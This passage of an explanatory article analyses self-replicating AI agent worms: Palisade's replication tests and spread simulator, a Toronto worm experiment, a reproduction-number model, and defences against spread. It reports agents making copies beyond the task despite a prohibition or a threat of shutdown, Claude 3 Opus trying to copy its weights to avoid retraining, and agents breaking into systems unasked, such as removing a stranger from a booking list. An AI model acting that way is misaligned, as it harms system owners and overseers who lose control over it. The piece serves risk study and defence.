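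The limit also does not apply to other exploits or other models. The same operator ran commands on 11 systems through the Marimo flaw, and the PaperCut attacker's agents, which also ran on a DeepSeek model, entered hundreds of servers. In Palisade's experiment, GPT-5.1 failed to produce a working copy in all 85 of its runs, which put the upper limit on its success rate at 3.5%. GPT-5.4, released only four months later, succeeded in a third of its runs.

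### Thirteen thousand copies in twelve hours

Palisade also built a public simulator of how far such agents could spread. According to The Decoder, it uses the replication times and success rates from the experiment, lets each copy make further copies, and assumes unlimited targets. In the simulation, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours.

A short calculation gives nearly the same number. If every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes, 81% of attempts succeed, and nobody removes a copy, the number of copies grows by a factor of 1.81 each round. After 16 rounds, or 12 hours, one copy becomes 1.81^16, or about 13,300. Another 12 hours would bring the total to more than 170 million, but the worm would run out of suitable servers long before then.

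Palisade's researchers call the 13,000 an upper limit. Under the formula, every machine is vulnerable and a copy can keep trying forever. The 81% also comes from an easy target that the agents did not have to find.

Using Opus's success rate also inflates the figure, because Opus installed a Qwen model, not itself. A chain could keep that rate only if every copy kept using Anthropic's service, which Anthropic could cut off. At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of one in three, the same 16 rounds would produce about 100 copies. That would still be a serious outbreak for one night, but it is far below 13,000 because the difference in success rates compounds with each round.

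### Machines that can run a model

If each copy has to run its own model, a target must have a suitable graphics card as well as a weakness. If one vulnerable machine in a hundred has such a card, R falls by a factor of 100. Air and colleagues expect suitable targets to become more common as companies install more cards and capable models get smaller.

The Toronto researchers' design partly avoids this obstacle by letting many copies share one captured model server, but the copies still need computing power. Suppose that one card can serve ten copies at full speed and that one captured machine in a hundred has a card. A worm on 200 machines would then have about two cards, enough to run 20 copies at full speed, so its 200 copies would each run at about a tenth of full speed. Each copy would try fewer machines before someone removed it, so the shortage of cards would still lower R, though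 through a different factor.

Defenders can also look for shared servers, because many machines keep contacting the same one. An attacker could use exposed model servers or stolen cloud accounts instead, but the owners can shut these down.

### Whether an agent would spread unasked

METR, the evaluation group that tested early agents in 2023, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. According to Air and colleagues' summary, it treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate threat from a person's misuse of a model. It describes a possible danger, and agents were still poor at setting up lasting copies when METR wrote it.

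Models' ability to carry out self-spreading intrusions has since clearly improved, but the evidence that they have any tendency to do so has strengthened much less clearly. A rogue agent also faces a difficulty that a worm's author doesn't, because if it runs on a closed model and can't steal its own weights, it can spread only a weaker open-weight model, which has no particular reason to share its aims.

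*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would copy themselves without being explicitly told to. The researchers put 21 models in charge of a service on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines whose software can start and stop copies of a program. In one scenario, heavy demand overloaded the service and the agent had to restore it. In the other, an automatic process kept shutting down copies of the service, and the agent had to keep it available. Each model had ten trials per scenario. The researchers counted how often an agent made more copies than the task required, which they call overuse.

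| Model | Overuse when overloaded | Overuse under threat of shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 80% | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |

More than half of the models showed what Zhang and colleagues call a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication. The reversal in the table means that a model's restraint in one situation is a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

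However, the term "self-replication" overstates this behaviour. Starting more copies is the standard remedy for an overloaded service, and the instructions in the second scenario told the agent to ensure "uninterrupted service availability". The agents already had permission to use the cluster and did not break into anything. The closed models ran on their developers' servers, so a new "copy" of Claude duplicated only the service that called the model, not its weights. Starting too many copies is a real fault in an agent that manages servers, but a cautious engineer might do the same.

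A variation on the overload test is more relevant, because the researchers forbade the agents to use the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in two trials of ten, down from nine. When the researchers added that failure would lead to its shutdown, it made copies in three. The rise amounts to one trial, though Zhang and colleagues see a concerning tendency in it. Their results also show that only Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying altogether, although they write that the Claude models did. Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in all ten trials, though never more than the task needed. The fact that models made copies despite a plain prohibition is better evidence of risk than the rise from two trials to three.

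Models have also tried to copy their weights in other staged tests. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own tests, even though the models' measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

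Outside such tests, agents have broken into systems without being asked to. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to get help with an assignment. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) relays more of the Australian gym story. A user asked the agent whether it could move them up a waiting list, and it tried out a flaw in the booking system and removed a stranger from the list. Neither case involved an agent that copied itself to survive. Both suggest that rogue replication is more likely to happen because extra copies would help an agent finish a job than because it is trying to survive. Air and colleagues argue that training for long tasks could also produce a drive for self-preservation, because an agent that keeps running gets more done, but this is still a prediction.

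### Why developers dropped the threshold

Leading developers once treated replication as a reason to hold back a model. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, listed it among the abilities that would require stricter safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded replication to a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require stricter safeguards, and in February 2026 it removed replication from that set of thresholds.

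Under OpenAI's earlier framework, the company could release a model only if its risk in each tracked category was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and one of those categories included replication. In April 2025, OpenAI moved replication to a list of research topics, saying it did not yet understand the threat well enough (*Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the revision split experts, and that some praised its stronger emphasis on emerging threats such as replication. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that replication should have stayed in a tracked category, because a company that prepares only for harms it can describe in detail will miss others.

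The change leaves a smaller gap in safeguards against worms than it seems to, because OpenAI's definition of the research topic excludes harm that depends on abilities the company tracks elsewhere, such as hacking. A model that could break into well-protected systems would trigger safeguards under the cybersecurity category whether or not it could copy itself. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, names Astra as the first model to meet that category's "Critical" threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also still lists loss of control among the risks the company assesses.

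thezvi's objection is stronger for rogue replication, because an agent could rent machines with money it had earned or stolen, without hacking anything. The companies' decision to lower the status of this ability also looks worse in hindsight, since the ability was improving quickly at the time. OpenAI may yet reverse its decision. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of its framework.

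But no threshold at either company would stop a worm that runs on Qwen. The models best suited to a worm are small and open, and other developers have already released them.

### Where experts disagree

Jeff Watkins, the consultant who called Palisade's attack a series of standard intrusion steps, told Live Science that the realistic near-term danger is criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks. He ranks self-replication below ransomware, stolen credentials and ordinary software flaws. O'Reilly, a critic quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, points out that malware has copied itself for decades but that, as far as he knows, nobody has yet made it carry a language model in the wild. Events since May support them. Criminals have used agents to break into hundreds of servers, and investigators have reported no language-model worm.

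The security researcher Thomas Ptacek is less reassured by the limits of current open models. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying in July that an open-weight model from 2025 with a good penetration-testing harness could escape a sandbox like OpenAI's and then "scan/hack in most networks".

The Toronto experiment is the best evidence for Ptacek's view, because its worm ran on such a model and took control of 70% of the machines. But every machine had a planted weakness. On AISI's range, the newer GLM-5.2 stalled partway through a 32-step chain, although AISI did not build a special harness for it. The claim about "most networks" is plausible for networks with an unpatched server or a reused password somewhere, but doubtful for well-run ones.

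Ptacek and Watkins can both be right, because Ptacek's claim is about how easy it has become to break in, and Watkins's is about who will use that ability first. Easier break-ins make automated crime worse immediately, but a worm also needs the other factors in R to be high enough. Palisade and Watkins disagree about how long those factors will stay low. Palisade expects the barriers to fall as models improve, while Watkins points to the hardware that the strongest models need.

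### Defences against each factor

R is the product of four factors, so several partial defences together can stop a worm that none of them would stop alone. In the laboratory example, halving each factor cuts R from 3.3 to about 0.2.

Faster patching lowers the share of vulnerable machines. Updating within four days of the warning was enough to avoid the main PaperCut campaign, but a monthly schedule is too slow for software exposed to the internet. Patching doesn't fix insecure settings, which the Toronto worm also exploited.

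Network separation limits which machines a copy can reach. The evidence that it works is weaker than its reputation suggests, because the Toronto researchers only predict that it would have slowed their worm. Zero Energy had separate groups of machines, but OpenAI's Astra models still reached the protected group, helped by the router error. Separation should work better against a small model that struggles with each new obstacle.

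Controlling credentials makes break-ins harder and keeps one from leading to the next. The second wave in the Toronto run with leaked passwords shows that owners have to change stolen passwords when they remove a worm. They also need to limit in advance what each account can do, since the passwords in Palisade's chain all carried administrator rights. The same precautions make it harder for an attacker to rent graphics cards on a victim's cloud account.

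An alarm for large file transfers can catch a copy while it is being installed, but it would miss any copy that sends its requests to a model elsewhere. Air and colleagues also list unusual activity on graphics cards, new inference servers and network scanning as signs of a copy at work. On an office network, where nobody has reason to run an inference server, a new one is probably a better sign than a large transfer.

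Defenders' own agents could help most by removing copies quickly, which lowers the number of machines each copy can attack. Suppose a copy attacks one vulnerable machine an hour and succeeds a third of the time. If it survives for two and a half days, about as long as OpenAI's agents kept their access to Hugging Face's production systems, R is 20. If defenders remove it within two hours, R is about 0.7. Hugging Face was slow to respond to its alerts, so a faster detector alone would not have been enough.

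Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests that people may need to release agents onto the internet as "white blood cells" against hostile ones. Using such agents on a company's own network is a reasonable extension of existing tools, and the Toronto researchers propose adapting their worm to find and patch weaknesses. But defending other people's machines this way would mean entering them without permission, and an agent that exceeded its instructions could do the kind of damage it was meant to prevent.

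Patching, careful handling of passwords and quick removal also protect against automated crime. But such crime has no threshold below which it dies out, because the attacker doesn't need one victim's machine to reach the next. Defences that cut R (the average number of machines each infected machine infects) to 0.5 would end a worm after a few machines, while a criminal with a list of 10,000 servers could still attack all of them.
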